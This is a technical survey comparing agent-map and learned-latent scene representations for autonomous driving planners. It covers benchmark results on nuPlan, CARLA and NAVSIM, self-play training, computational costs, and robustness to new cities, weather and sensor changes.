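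A planner can make its rules less rigid by ranking them. If every path that makes progress breaks some rule, it can cross the centre line to pass a stopped lorry but still reject any path that leads to a collision. To do this safely, it must distinguish a broken-down lorry from one waiting at a traffic light, and it must know how far the opposite lane is clear. Each exception therefore adds to what the perception system must detect correctly.

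## Which drives better, and what does each cost?

Planners that use agent maps often have higher published scores, but the tests are rarely equal. A planner on an agent map usually receives privileged input, while a planner on a learned latent usually starts from camera images. If the agent-map planner drives better, the reason may be its representation, or just that it didn't have to detect other road users. This advantage can be large. PlanT lost 24 of its 81 points in CARLA when a perception network supplied its list of objects.

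### A one-line rule against neural networks

Karnchanachari and colleagues compared four simple planners in nuPlan's simulator. All four received accurate tracks and maps, so the results compare hand-written with learned planning and provide no evidence about learned latents of the scene.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
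| IDM (rule-based) | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Raster planner (learned) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| UrbanDriver (learned, vector input) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a rule for following the vehicle ahead. The planner searches the map for lane centre lines that lead to its goal, then sets its acceleration with one formula:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap it tries to keep. Engineers choose the maximum acceleration a and the exponent δ, which controls how gradually the car approaches its target speed. With a = 1 m/s², δ = 4, v₀ = 15 m/s and s* = 10 m, a car travelling at 10 m/s with a 20 m gap speeds up at 0.55 m/s². If the gap shrinks to 5 m, it brakes at 3.2 m/s².

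UrbanDriver predicted what the human driver did much better than IDM, but drove worse. Once UrbanDriver controls the car, its small errors build up and lead it into situations unlike those in its training data. IDM avoids this problem because it isn't trained on data.

Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that reactive traffic may give IDM an unfair advantage, because the simulated cars follow a similar rule. IDM's lead over UrbanDriver shrinks from 0.09 to 0.05 with replayed traffic, so this similarity may explain part of the lead but probably not all of it.

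Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, extended IDM into a planner called PDM-Closed. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and heading. It then generates 15 candidate paths by running IDM at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along the lane centre and lines one metre to either side. PDM-Closed simulates four seconds of each path, scores them for safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules, and follows the best. If the best path leads to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop instead.

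In the van example, the forecast puts the bicycle in the car's path just when the car would arrive if it held 10 m/s, so the planner would choose a slower candidate.

On 1,118 nuPlan scenes, PDM-Closed scored 92 out of 100 with reactive traffic and 93 with replayed traffic, while IDM scored 77 and 76. The best learned planner was the raster-based PlanCNN, with 72 and 73. It beat the vector-based UrbanDriver by at least 20 points, although the vector format did better than the raster format in nuPlan's own baselines. Dauner and colleagues suggest that PlanCNN did well because it doesn't receive the car's own motion as input, so it can't just continue that motion.

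PDM-Closed's score overstates how well it would drive on a road. The planner chooses paths using nearly the same criteria that the benchmark uses for scoring, and it applies them to exact information. The recorded human driving scored 94 with replayed traffic but only 80 with reactive traffic, probably because the human was responding to cars that behave differently in the reactive test. A planner can therefore beat 80 in that test without driving better than a person.

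An early version of a related planner, PDM-Hybrid, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. PDM-Hybrid adds a small network that corrects the path beyond the first two seconds. The network doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84, but it left the closed-loop scores unchanged because the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of the path. The higher open-loop score still helped in the challenge, which averaged open-loop and closed-loop results. Karnchanachari and colleagues call the winner mostly rule-based, though the published version is entirely rule-based in closed-loop driving.

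### What has overtaken PDM-Closed

PDM-Closed does much worse in unusual situations. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested it on scenes with jaywalkers, parked cars in the way and difficult lane changes. Its overall score was the best of the planners tested, but only 42%. It got past a parked car in just one of ten overtaking scenes, the one with no oncoming traffic. With jaywalkers, it did worse than plain IDM. The paper points out that PDM-Closed considers only the next two seconds when it compares speeds.

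Newer learned planners have caught up in some conditions. Zhang, Xia and colleagues, who developed the LAP planner, report these nuPlan scores, with replayed traffic before the slash and reactive traffic after it:

| Planner | Standard scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 / 92.1 | 65.1 / 75.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.6 / 82.8 | 75.4 / 69.0 |
| LAP | 89.4 / 82.2 | 78.5 / 70.5 |
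| Diffusion Planner with refinement | 94.2 / 92.8 | 78.9 / 81.7 |
| LAP with refinement | 95.0 / 92.0 | 78.1 / 79.9 |
| Recorded human driving | 93.5 / 80.3 | 86.0 / 68.8 |

In hard scenes with replayed traffic, LAP beat PDM-Closed by 13 points without hand-written rules. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed beat LAP by almost five points. The planners that beat PDM-Closed in both conditions use refinement, a final stage that applies PDM's scoring rules to the network's output. Refinement added nearly 13 points to Diffusion Planner's score in the hard reactive scenes but slightly lowered LAP's score in the hard replayed ones. Zhang, Xia and colleagues suggest that LAP's decisions may already be better than PDM's scoring in complex scenes.

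All these planners take an engineered description of the scene as input. LAP's learned latent describes paths, so its success doesn't show how well a learned latent can replace the agent map.

### Failures with exact information

On the CARLA tests of the time, PlanT (Renz et al., 2022) matched the rule-based expert it imitated. It ran 5.3 times as fast as pixel-based planning, but that figure excludes the time a real car would need to turn its sensor data into a list of objects.

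PlanT 2.0, its 2025 successor, again matched its expert on medium-length routes, with a driving score of 74.7 against 73. On CARLA's long validation routes, which average 12.4 km and include harder situations, Gerstenecker and colleagues report a normalised score of 28.6 for PlanT 2.0 and 61.6 for the expert. The best sensor-based planner in their comparison scored 4.9. Exact information therefore helped a great deal, but it didn't bring PlanT 2.0 close to the expert.

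Some of the reasons are already familiar, such as the planner's habit of swerving for roadworks in the opposite lane. Gerstenecker and colleagues found several more:

- The expert always changed lanes along similar curves. When they moved the car closer to an obstacle than usual, the planner did not steepen its path enough and planned a collision.
- The expert passed obstacles with very little room to spare, so small errors in the copied path were enough to scrape them.
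- In one scenario, a parked car always pulls out in front. The planner learned to slow down before the parked car moved. When they placed the car less than 6 m away, it planned to drive on at 36 km/h and hit the parked car.
- The training data contained no collisions. After a crash, the planner often kept accelerating.

These faults come mainly from the expert and a lack of variety in the data. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect sensor-based planners trained in CARLA to share them, so the faults are weak evidence against agent maps. They do show that accurate perception is not enough for good planning. The collisions with fences, however, happened because the planner's input had no field for a fence.

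On Bench2Drive, whose routes are only about 150 m long, the gap between privileged and sensor-based planners is smaller. Gerstenecker and colleagues gave these results in November 2025:

| Planner | Input | Driving score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw2Drive | Sensors | 71.4 | 50.2 |
| TransFuser++ | Sensors | 84.2 | 67.3 |
| SimLingo | Sensors | 85.1 | 67.3 |
| HiP-AD | Sensors | 86.8 | 69.1 |
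| Think2Drive | Privileged | 91.9 | 85.4 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Privileged | 92.4 | 83.8 |
| Rule-based expert | Privileged | 97.0 | 92.3 |

PlanT 2.0 leads HiP-AD by about six points in driving score and 15 in success rate. Comparing Think2Drive with Raw2Drive is more informative, because both use reinforcement learning with world models. Think2Drive receives exact scene information and scores 20 points more. Their training also differs in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the lead in the lower half of the table comes from privileged input. Think2Drive also practises in a learned latent space, so the table doesn't divide neatly into agent maps and latents.

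### Results from camera images

NAVSIM gives most planners real sensor data instead of privileged input. On the original version of the benchmark, the best planners already come close to the human score. ReDrive, which uses no object or lane labels, is about four points below the human score.

Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems*, measured how much a larger encoder contributes. They trained one planner, RecogDrive, with either a vision-language model, which processes images and text, or a smaller network that processes only images as its encoder.

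| Training | Vision-language encoder | Vision-only encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 86.3 | 85.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 88.9 |

The larger encoder added at most two points of PDMS, while reinforcement learning added three to five. Each encoder did much better than the other in 2–3% of scenes, and the planner with the vision-language model tended to drive more aggressively. Running both versions and using a learned scorer to choose between their paths raised PDMS to 92.1.

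Zhang, Tian and colleagues compare planners on NAVSIM's second version, grouping them by whether they were trained on perception labels. Every camera-based planner in the comparison plans from a learned latent. "Matched" marks the planners trained with feature matching.

| Planner | Perception labels | Standard scenes (EPDMS) | Difficult scenes (EPDMS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | Yes | 83.6 | 27.6 |
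| TransFuser, matched | Yes | 89.0 | 31.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | Yes | 84.5 | 30.5 |
| DiffusionDrive, matched | Yes | 91.9 | 35.8 |
| Rap (reimplemented) | No | 72.8 | 32.8 |
| Rap, matched | No | 83.7 | 49.2 |
| ViRA-Diffusion, matched | No | 92.3 | – |
| PDM-Closed, exact agent map | – | – | 56.6 |

In standard scenes, the best planner without perception labels scored 0.4 points higher than the best planner with them. That difference is too small to favour either, particularly as the two imitated different vision networks. Recorded human driving scored 97.9.

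In difficult scenes, PDM-Closed scored highest, but its input was the exact agent map. In the first stage, which uses recorded images, it stayed on the drivable area in 98.8% of scenes, against 90.7% for the matched version of Rap. An exact map makes it much easier to stay on the road, so the privileged input probably accounts for a good part of PDM-Closed's lead. Rap avoided at-fault collisions better, scoring 96.7 against 94.4. PDM-Closed scored higher for progress, 100 against 85.2, as expected, since NAVSIM measures progress against a rule-based planner with privileged input.

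Zhang, Tian and colleagues call planners like Rap "perception-free", which may also suggest that such planners need fewer labels than they do. Rap chooses among paths by scoring them. If a planner learns its scores from NAVSIM's measures, it depends indirectly on labelled boxes and road maps, because NAVSIM's collision and off-road checks use both.

The ranking changes again in closed loop. HUGSIM is a simulator that reconstructs real streets in 3D from camera images and renders new views as the car moves. Zhang, Tian and colleagues ran the NAVSIM-trained planners in it without further training. Matched DiffusionDrive scored 28.6 out of 100 and matched Rap only 10.3, although Rap had been well ahead in NAVSIM's difficult scenes. A lead of a few points on one benchmark is poor evidence that one planner drives better than another, and even weaker evidence that one representation is better.

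The fairest test of the representations is still a 2022 comparison in which PlanT beat TransFuser by about ten points without privileged input. The result favours the agent map, but it comes from one pair of planners in one simulator, and both planners are old for this field.

### Paying for labels or for simulation

People or offline software must label boxes and lanes to train the perception networks behind an agent map. A planner with a learned latent can do without these labels, as LAW does by predicting the next latent. *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) presents SSR, which also drops the perception tasks. SSR uses the navigation command to reduce the scene to a small set of tokens, and it also trains on how the scene changes over time. The paper claims leading performance with minimal resources but says that simple commands may limit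 SSR in complex traffic. If the command determines which parts of the scene the tokens describe, the tokens could omit something important when the command is as simple as "turn left".

Doing without labels has a price too, since LAW's path errors and collision rate on nuScenes were higher without them.

Agent maps also make training faster, because they are compact lists of objects and a simulator can move thousands of cars without drawing images. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used this to train a planner entirely in a simulator called GigaFlow. In self-play, copies of the planner control the simulated road users and all learn from their rewards and penalties. GigaFlow simulates and trains on 42 years of driving per hour, about 370,000 times faster than real time, on one machine with eight GPUs (the processors used for training neural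 networks).

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports that its planner trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, with no human driving data. It then achieved the best results on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. Training took ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). At 42 years of simulated driving per hour, that comes to about 10,000 years. Covering 1.6 billion km in that time implies an average speed of 18 km/h, which is plausible for city traffic.

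These figures don't measure perception, and the simulated world was simple in other ways. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GigaFlow used only synthetic maps, and *SHRED* (2026) notes that GigaFlow's vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians all moved according to the same equations. A real pedestrian, unlike a vehicle, can stop instantly or step sideways.

Self-play results have also proved hard to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes planners based on GigaFlow's ideas and trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They usually turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without collisions, but fell short of GigaFlow's results. They ignored stop signs, collected reward at traffic lights without driving as intended, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

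The reliance on cooperation makes sense if every other driver in training is a copy of the planner. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports a related problem in planners trained by self-play for up to 100 billion steps. More training did not close the gap between how well they drove among their own copies and how well they drove among IDM cars. GigaFlow reduces this problem by varying the rewards during training, so the copies don't all drive alike.

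Self-play also needs a supply of different roads. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested planners in IDM traffic after training them on different numbers of maps:

| Training maps | Score (0 to 1) | At-fault collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 42.8 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 28.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 3.2 |
| 50,000 | 0.89 | 3.8 |

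Most of the improvement came from the first 1,000 maps. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to 100 maps reduced the at-fault collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8%. Adding three hours helped less, reducing the rate to 21.8%.

Planners that use camera images can also benefit from self-play, but training them takes more computation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains that simulators trade speed against realistic sensor data, and that earlier self-play for driving used only lists of objects and lines. It introduces a fast simulator that renders camera views and trains planners with a version of DAgger, in which the learner drives and an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches. This method needs less experience than reinforcement learning. *SHRED* mentions another approach, TerraTransfer, which first trains a planner by self-play and then aligns it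 with a pretrained vision network. Both approaches keep some of the speed of simple simulation while producing a planner that works from images.

### Comparing the costs

| Cost | Agent map | Learned latent |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Boxes and lanes for perception; none for a planner trained by self-play | Optional; SSR and LAW can train without perception labels |
| Training compute | About 12 GPU-hours for PlanT 2.0 and 1,900 for GigaFlow, plus perception | Training must process images as well as paths |
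| On-board latency | 19 ms for LAP, 203 ms for Diffusion Planner, plus perception | 20 ms for Rap, or 65 ms with a larger encoder, from images to path |
| Simulation speed | 42 years of driving per hour in GigaFlow | Slower, because the simulator must also produce images or latents |
| Design change | A new field needs new labels, a new detector output and a retrained planner | A new encoder needs a retrained planning head |

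The GPU-hours are estimates from the reported training times, and the GigaFlow figure assumes that one eight-GPU machine ran for the whole ten days. PlanT 2.0 trained for six hours on two older consumer GPUs, so a GPU-hour isn't the same amount of computation in both cases. Neither total includes training a perception system.

The latency figures come from different hardware as well. Zhang, Tian and colleagues timed Rap on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU that a car is unlikely to carry. Still, the table does not support the idea that agent maps are always faster. LAP takes about as long to plan from a finished description of the scene as Rap takes to process the images and plan. Rule-based planners can be slow too. Dauner and colleagues measured 91 ms for PDM-Closed, which has to simulate its 15 candidates, and 43 ms for PlanCNN. At 10 m/s, a car travels 0.9 m in 91 ms.

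An agent map is easy to redesign as long as its format stays the same. A team can replace the detector and keep the planner, although different detection errors may still affect how it drives. Planner experiments are also quick. Gerstenecker and colleagues compared nine ways of producing PlanT 2.0's path and trained each version three times, which at six hours per run takes about a week on two GPUs. Adding a field takes more work. To include fences on a real car, a team would need labelled fences, a detector that finds them and a planner retrained to use them.

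A learned latent can represent fences without a new field, as long as responding to them improves the network's performance on the training data. But a new encoder can change what every number in the latent means, and the old planning head will then no longer work. The team must train a new one and test the whole system again, because it can't assume that any earlier behaviour is unchanged.

### Faster computation and better plans

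An end-to-end planner can save computing time, plan better, or both. Sharing work between tasks can save time, and training the encoder to reduce errors in the planned path can improve planning.

PARA-Drive became nearly three times as fast without any change to its planned path. LAP is about ten times faster than Diffusion Planner. Both start from an engineered scene description, so no planning error reaches a camera network in either. They also do a similar amount of arithmetic, but LAP is faster because it refines its path in one or two steps, so fewer calculations have to wait for others to finish.

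ReDrive provides evidence for the other gain, because its plans improved when training used the planning error to adjust the encoder. Training this way takes more compute, but the encoder in the car stays the same size.

Feature matching also improves the plan without adding latency, but for a different reason. It raised Rap's score in standard scenes from 72.8 to 83.7 while latency stayed at 20 ms. Replacing Rap's encoder with a much larger one gave almost the same score, 83.8, but took 65 ms. Most of the improvement from feature matching came from imitating a pretrained vision network, so it isn't evidence that training everything on the final path works better.

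Ang and colleagues saved computation by running the vision-only version of their planner first and calling the larger vision-language model only when the scorer gave the resulting path a low score, which happened in about 15% of scenes. This combined planner reached a PDMS of 91.0, slightly more than the vision-language version alone, and processed 3.2 times as many scenes in the same time. A team using an agent map could similarly run a slower detector only in doubtful scenes. To get ReDrive's gain, the team would have to let the planning error pass back through the map, which a fixed confidence threshold prevents.

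## Why would a learned latent be more exposed when the surroundings change?

A fixed confidence threshold stops planning errors from correcting the detector, but it also stops small changes in the image from reaching the planner. If fog lowers a cyclist's detection score from 0.95 to 0.7, the agent map still contains the same box. A learned latent has no such cut-off, so the fog can change many of the numbers the planner receives, even if the cyclist is still easy to detect. This is the main reason to expect a planner that uses a learned latent to perform worse in unfamiliar surroundings. How much an agent map helps depends on what has changed.

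### Four kinds of shift

| What changes | Example | Effect on an agent map | Effect on a learned latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Fog, darkness, unfamiliar building materials | None, if perception still works | Any of its numbers may change |
| Sensors | A camera mounted lower or at a different angle | None, if engineers recalibrate the camera | Any of its numbers may change |
| Road layout and driving convention | Roundabouts, driving on the left | The map is different | The latent is different |
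| States the car reaches through its own errors | Half a metre off centre, pointing at the kerb | The map is different | The latent is different |

A move to a new city usually combines several of these shifts. Boston and Singapore differ in their buildings, light, junctions and the side of the road people drive on. Naeinian and colleagues trained planners in one city and tested them in another, but did not separate the effects of weather and lighting from those of geography. A lower score in a new city therefore doesn't show which kind of shift caused it.

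### The case for the agent map

An image depends on the scene s, meaning the road and everyone on it, and on the appearance a, such as the weather. Perception f computes an agent map from the image, and the planner π computes a path from the map. If perception works equally well in familiar weather a and unfamiliar weather a′, then

f(s, a) = f(s, a′) = s, and so π(f(s, a)) = π(f(s, a′))

Many different images can lead to the same agent map. As long as perception produces that map correctly, the planner gets the same input in fog as on a clear day and plans the same path.

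An encoder instead produces a latent z(s, a), which may depend on the weather as well as the scene. The planning head was trained only on latents from the recordings. Unfamiliar fog can produce a latent unlike any of them, and training does not determine what path the head will compute from it. Naeinian and colleagues warn that a planner may fail badly in a new city if its latents carry cues specific to the training city. A test in the training cities would miss the problem, because the cues still work there.

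However, the latent doesn't have to depend on the weather. If the recordings cover enough kinds of weather, an encoder that responds to cyclists the same way in all of them will have a lower loss. A latent that contains no information about the weather protects the planner just as an agent map does. But engineers exclude the weather from an agent map by not giving the map a field for it, while a latent excludes it only if training happens to have that effect.

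Perception must also keep working when a sensor moves. Suppose the software estimates distance from the angle at which an object meets the road. For a camera 1.5 m above flat ground, a cyclist 23.5 m ahead meets the road 3.7° below the horizontal. If a knock tilts the camera by one degree and nobody recalibrates it, the software will place the cyclist at 18 m or 32 m, depending on the direction of the tilt. After recalibration, the maps are correct again and the old planner can keep using them. Many BEV feature grids also use the camera's measured position, so recalibration puts their features back in the right cells. But a van looks different from a new height, so the numbers in those cells may still change.

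Keeping appearance out of the planner's input is useful only when appearance shouldn't affect the plan, and fog should affect it. A car that can see 15 m ahead, with a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², has to stay below about 9 m/s to stop in time. If the agent map has no field for visibility, the planner has no input that would make it slow down from 10 m/s on a road that appears empty. A latent can retain information about the fog, and if drivers in the recordings slowed down in fog, the planner can learn to do so too.

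### A cyclist, a brick wall and some fog

An invented example shows how a latent can fail while an agent map holds, and the reverse. Suppose the latent is a single number,

z = 0.6 × cyclist + 0.4 × brick wall

Each signal runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly visible), and the planner brakes if z is above 0.5. In the training city, cyclists and brick walls always appear together, so z is 1 when the car should brake and 0 when it shouldn't. Weights of 1 and 0 would have worked equally well on this data, and nothing in training favoured them. The wall has become a shortcut, like the car's own deceleration in earlier examples.

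The alternative is a detector that responds only to the cyclist and deletes boxes with a score below 0.5.

| Situation | Cyclist signal | z | Planner using the latent | Planner using the agent map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home city, clear | 1.0 | 1.00 | Brakes | Brakes |
| Home city, fog | 0.7 | 0.82 | Brakes | Brakes |
| City without brick, clear | 1.0 | 0.60 | Brakes | Brakes |
| City without brick, fog | 0.7 | 0.42 | Drives on | Brakes |
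| Home city, dense fog | 0.4 | 0.64 | Brakes | Drives on |
| City without brick, dense fog | 0.4 | 0.24 | Drives on | Drives on |

With the latent, neither fog nor the new city does harm alone, but the car fails to brake when they occur together. Engineers who tested one change at a time would miss this fault.

In moderate fog, the detector keeps the box at a score of 0.7, so the planner receives the same agent map as on a clear day. In dense fog, the score falls to 0.4, the software deletes the box, and the map shows the planner an empty road. At home, the latent does better in dense fog. The shortcut of relying on the wall, which causes a collision in the other city, prevents one here by making up for the weak cyclist signal.

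The example favours the agent map by assuming that the detector ignores walls. A detector is also a trained network, so one trained only in the home city could have learned the same formula as the latent. Its score in the foggy new city would then be 0.42, and the cyclist would disappear from the map.

A detector seems less likely to learn this shortcut, for two reasons. Its labels give each cyclist's position, so its loss is higher if it draws the box around the wall. Engineers can also train it on labelled photographs from many cities, including cities where they have no recordings of human driving to train the planner. But neither reason guarantees that the detector will work in a particular new city.

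### From a simulator to a real truck

In *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (2018), Müller, Koltun and colleagues tested the idea by training a planner entirely in simulation and then using it to drive a real one-fifth-scale truck without further training.

A perception network first marks each pixel of the camera image as road or not road, a process called segmentation. The planner takes the segmented picture and a command to go left, right or straight on, and outputs the directions of two waypoints 5 m and 20 m ahead. A simple controller turns these into steering and throttle. The picture is an engineered representation, though it isn't an agent map, because it keeps the camera's point of view and doesn't list separate objects. Segmentation removes texture, lighting and weather, and leaves the shape of the road, the position of the camera and the outlines of anything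 blocking the road. Müller and colleagues varied the camera's position during training because it still affects the picture.

The planner learned from 28 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator, in one town and in clear weather. They then tested it in a second town and in cloudy weather after rain, with 25 trips in each combination, and compared it with planners that had a different input or output:

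- **Camera images to steering and throttle.** The success rate fell to a quarter in the new town. In the new weather, the planner didn't complete a single trip.
- **Camera images to waypoints.** This planner succeeded about twice as often in the new town, but also completed no trips in the new weather.
- **Segmentation to steering and throttle.** The planner completed some trips in the new weather but was weak overall.
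- **Segmentation to waypoints.** This combination did best in the new town and in the new weather.

Outputting waypoints helped the planners that used camera images in the new town but not in the new weather. Segmentation helped in the new weather, as one would expect from the argument for engineered representations. Training an image planner in 12 other kinds of weather also helped, but less.

On real roads, the truck had to reach the end of a street from 11 starting points, between 10 and 50 m away. With segmentation and waypoints, it succeeded in nine of 11 trials (82%), and in all 11 when the planner had also trained on artificially altered images. The best planner using camera images directly succeeded in three. On three longer routes, 2.8 km in total, the full system missed four of 23 turns at the first attempt and needed help once, after driving two wheels onto the kerb and getting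 stuck.

The result depends heavily on the perception network. Müller and colleagues measured its accuracy as the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is a perfect match. A network trained in simulation scored 97.5 on simulated images but only 56.7 on real ones. The network they used in the truck was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of more than 20,000 labelled street photographs from dozens of cities. It scored 92.2 on simulated images and 87.4 on real ones. The truck could not have driven with an engineered representation alone; it also needed a perception network trained on varied real images.

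The planners that used camera images directly never trained on real images, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the engineered representation and how much from training on real photographs. A fairer comparison would have used an image planner whose encoder had also trained on real streets. The experiment does show a practical benefit of the engineered interface, since it lets a team train perception on real photographs and the planner in a simulator, then join them.

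Müller and colleagues also trained the planner on the perception network's actual output, including its mistakes. A planner trained on perfect input, such as the exact object tracks in nuPlan, faces a distribution shift when it first runs on real perception output.

The task was much simpler than city driving because the training data contained no other road users. The picture also left out lane markings, signs and traffic lights. With a real agent map, perception would have to keep working for all of these.

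### Predicting from predictions

Some planners that use latents have a further source of error. To look more than one step ahead, a latent world model f has to start from its own last prediction, along with the car's next action a:

ẑ₁ = f(z₀, a₀), ẑ₂ = f(ẑ₁, a₁), ẑ₃ = f(ẑ₂, a₂), …

Only z₀ comes from real images. Every prediction after the first starts from a predicted latent, which already contains an error and may be unlike any latent in the training data. *SkipWorld* (2026), on planning for visual navigation, attributes part of the problem to the usual training method, in which each prediction starts from a true history. During planning, the model has to work from its own earlier predictions instead. *SkipWorld* therefore also trains the model on sequences of its own predictions.

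Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how fast the error can grow. Let Δ be the largest error the model can make in one step, and let K be the largest factor by which one step can increase the difference between two states. After n steps,

error ≤ Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

With Δ = 0.1 and ten steps, the limit is 0.45 for K = 0.8, 1.0 for K = 1 and 2.6 for K = 1.2. Old errors fade if differences shrink from step to step, but the first error matters most if differences grow.

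Δ has to hold for every state and action, and new surroundings are likely to break this condition. A model with a one-step error of 0.1 in familiar surroundings might have an error of 0.3 in fog, which would triple the limit after any number of steps. Engineers can't calculate the new limit in advance without knowing how large the error in fog will be.

The proof also covers a model that predicts the positions of road users in an agent map by the same repeated steps. In practice, however, engineers can easily recognise some bad predictions in an agent map, such as a cyclist who jumps 10 m sideways in a tenth of a second. The same error is harder to recognise in a latent because it appears only as a different set of numbers.

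*Dreamer-SAC* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how prediction errors grow in a latent world model in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The model predicted five steps ahead on 512 recorded drives, using the actions the car had taken. The average error in the predicted reward rose from 0.86 after one step to 3.70 after five. The similarity between predicted and real latents, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, fell from 0.44 to 0.37, so most of the mismatch was present after one step. The drives came from the model's training data, so these errors arose without any change of surroundings.

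Imagined driving was still useful for training. Without predicted steps, the planner's average return (total reward per drive) was −2.6, because the car learned to stand still to avoid collisions. The return was 371 with five predicted steps and 286 with 20, so predicting too far ahead made the planner worse.

Li, Cao and colleagues also compared their planner with DreamerV3, which trains only on predicted experience. DreamerV3 drove faster and had 2.9 collisions per kilometre, against 1.6 for their planner. They suggest that DreamerV3 had learned to exploit errors in its world model. That may explain part of the gap, but when they removed real experience from their own method, its return fell only from 371 to 348. Other differences between the two methods probably account for much of the gap.

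Many driving planners avoid most of this problem. *Latent-WAM* (2026) describes single-step prediction as the standard for latent world models in driving. LAW, for instance, predicts only one step during training, so its errors cannot build up. A car that encodes new images several times a second can also discard its old predictions each time. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists regular correction from observations among the ways to limit error growth. The risk is greatest for planners that compare predicted futures many steps long, or that were trained to drive inside a world model.

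### When the agent map changes too

The agent map records the road layout, so a new layout changes the map. For a planner trained in Boston, a correct map of Singapore shows the car in an unfamiliar lane, with oncoming traffic on the opposite side from Boston. Better perception can't help because the map is already correct. In nuPlan, a planner trained only in Las Vegas did worse in other cities even with accurate tracks and road maps.

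Sometimes driving conventions change without any change in the map. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in much of Europe this is illegal. The lanes, the signal and the other cars could be identical. Unless someone adds a field for the local rule, a planner can't determine from the map whether to wait.

Left-hand traffic is easier to handle with an agent map than with a latent. An engineer can reverse the sign of every sideways position and heading, run the existing planner on the mirrored scene, and mirror the path back. Mirroring a camera image also reverses the writing on signs and may produce unfamiliar latents. But mirroring doesn't help with a junction whose shape wasn't in the training data.

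Driving on the other side of the road may matter less than it seems. Naeinian and colleagues found that the planners they tested usually lost more performance when they trained in Boston and drove in Singapore than the other way round. They suggest that the planners had learned the structure of right-hand traffic. But the driving side changes whichever city the planners train in, so it can't explain the asymmetry without some other difference between the cities or their data.

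An agent map also doesn't stop the car's own small errors from building up. Bansal and colleagues trained ChauffeurNet on about 60 days of driving, with a separate perception system producing its maps, and found that imitation alone was not enough. In 20 simulated approaches to a parked car, every version except the final one hit it about half the time. The final version, trained with altered paths and penalties for collisions, hit it about 10% of the time, and in some of those cases there was too little time to steer around the car.

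Bansal and colleagues made the altered paths by redrawing the map, but a latent world model can also produce such examples. The 2024 survey *Exploring the Interplay Between Video Generation and World Models in Autonomous Driving* describes a planner that learns to recover from its errors by practising in states sampled from the latent space. The quality of this practice depends on the accuracy of the world model, which is likely to be lowest in the states that the recordings cover least.

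## How large is the loss in a new city or in bad weather?

If learned latents are more vulnerable than agent maps to unfamiliar surroundings, planners that use latents should lose more performance in a new city. Published tests show large losses for both, but researchers measured the losses in different ways, and the main test of an agent map left out perception.

### From Boston to Singapore

LAW is a planner that learns partly by predicting its own next latent. Naeinian and colleagues trained it on nuScenes recordings from one city and tested it in the other without further training. They tried 19 versions of the encoder and kept the rest of the planner the same.

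LAW normally uses an encoder pretrained by supervised learning on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With this encoder, the planner trained in Boston had an average path error of 0.60 m in Boston and 5.86 m in Singapore, 9.77 times as much. Its collision rate rose from 0.32% to 6.19%. When the planner was trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, path error rose only 1.28-fold, from 0.87 m to 1.11 m.

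Other encoders started from self-supervised training, which needs no labels. One method, I-JEPA, predicts the latents of hidden parts of an image, much as ReDrive's encoder does for video. After I-JEPA training on nuScenes driving images, the best version's path error rose by a factor of only 1.20 between Boston and Singapore. These are some of the path errors in metres:

| Encoder | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
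|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 0.60 | 5.86 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| I-JEPA, ImageNet | 0.59 | 3.61 | 0.73 | 5.60 |
| I-JEPA, driving images, square | 0.61 | 4.05 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| I-JEPA, driving images, wide | 0.79 | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 1.53 | 3.76 | 3.70 | 3.81 |

The loss in Singapore is probably real. Each figure comes from a single training run, but 17 of the 19 planners trained in Boston had a path error of at least 3.5 m in Singapore.

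The evidence that driving-specific pretraining fixes the problem is much weaker. The best version used wide images, which keep the camera picture's proportions. The same pretraining with square images left an error of 4.05 m. The wide version also had a larger error in Singapore after training there (2.50 m) than after training in Boston (0.95 m). Training in the test city should help, so the Singapore training run probably went wrong.

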